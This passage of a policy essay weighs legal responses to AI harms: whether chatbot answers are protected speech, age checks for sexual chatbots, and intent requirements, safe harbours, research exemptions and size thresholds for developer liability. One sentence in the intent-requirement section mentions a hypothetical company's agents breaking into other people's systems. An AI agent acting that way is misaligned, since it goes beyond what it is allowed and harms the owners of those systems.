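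Whether a chatbot's answers are speech at all is less settled. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that they were. But users also have a right to receive information, and a company could invoke that right to defend its chatbot. Age checks are easier to justify. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six to three, a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. A state could cite that decision to defend age checks for sexual chatbots. The decision would be much less useful for defending a law like Tennessee's original bill, which would have made it a felony to train AI to comfort people of any age.

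### Four ways to reduce the cost

Legislators could require a more serious state of mind, such as purpose instead of recklessness. This would protect a developer that knows in general that some customers will misuse its product. But it would also protect careless companies, including one that keeps running agents after those agents have broken into other people's systems. Accomplice law already requires intent in most American cases, so the change would add little protection there. Craigslist's decision suggests that an intent requirement reassures companies only if the law clearly defines the forbidden act.

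A safe harbour protects a company that follows a published standard. An image service might be immune from prosecution for its customers' deepfakes if it tested its filters every three months, kept account records and acted on complaints within two days. The company would know in advance what it had to do, which it would not under a general defence of taking reasonable steps. But the standard can become outdated within months, and large companies are likely to have the most influence over its contents. A standard that requires companies mainly to publish information, as the RISE Act would, also does little for safety. A better safe harbour would expire unless officials renewed it, and would not cover a company that ignored a specific warning.

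Research exemptions allow otherwise criminal acts by people looking for ways to prevent harm. Offenders may claim to be researchers, so governments tend to limit exemptions to approved people. Britain's planned defence for security researchers would have covered only about 300 of them. An exemption could instead depend on conduct, such as registering a test beforehand, keeping the results secure and deleting illegal images afterwards. That would cover little-known academics and still exclude most people who falsely claim, after their arrest, that they were doing research.

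Size thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But small suppliers can also do serious harm, as nudification companies have. Thresholds make more sense for audits and reports, which cost a ten-person company proportionately far more than they cost Google. A ban on selling tools built for harmful use needs no threshold, because an honest start-up can obey it at almost no cost.
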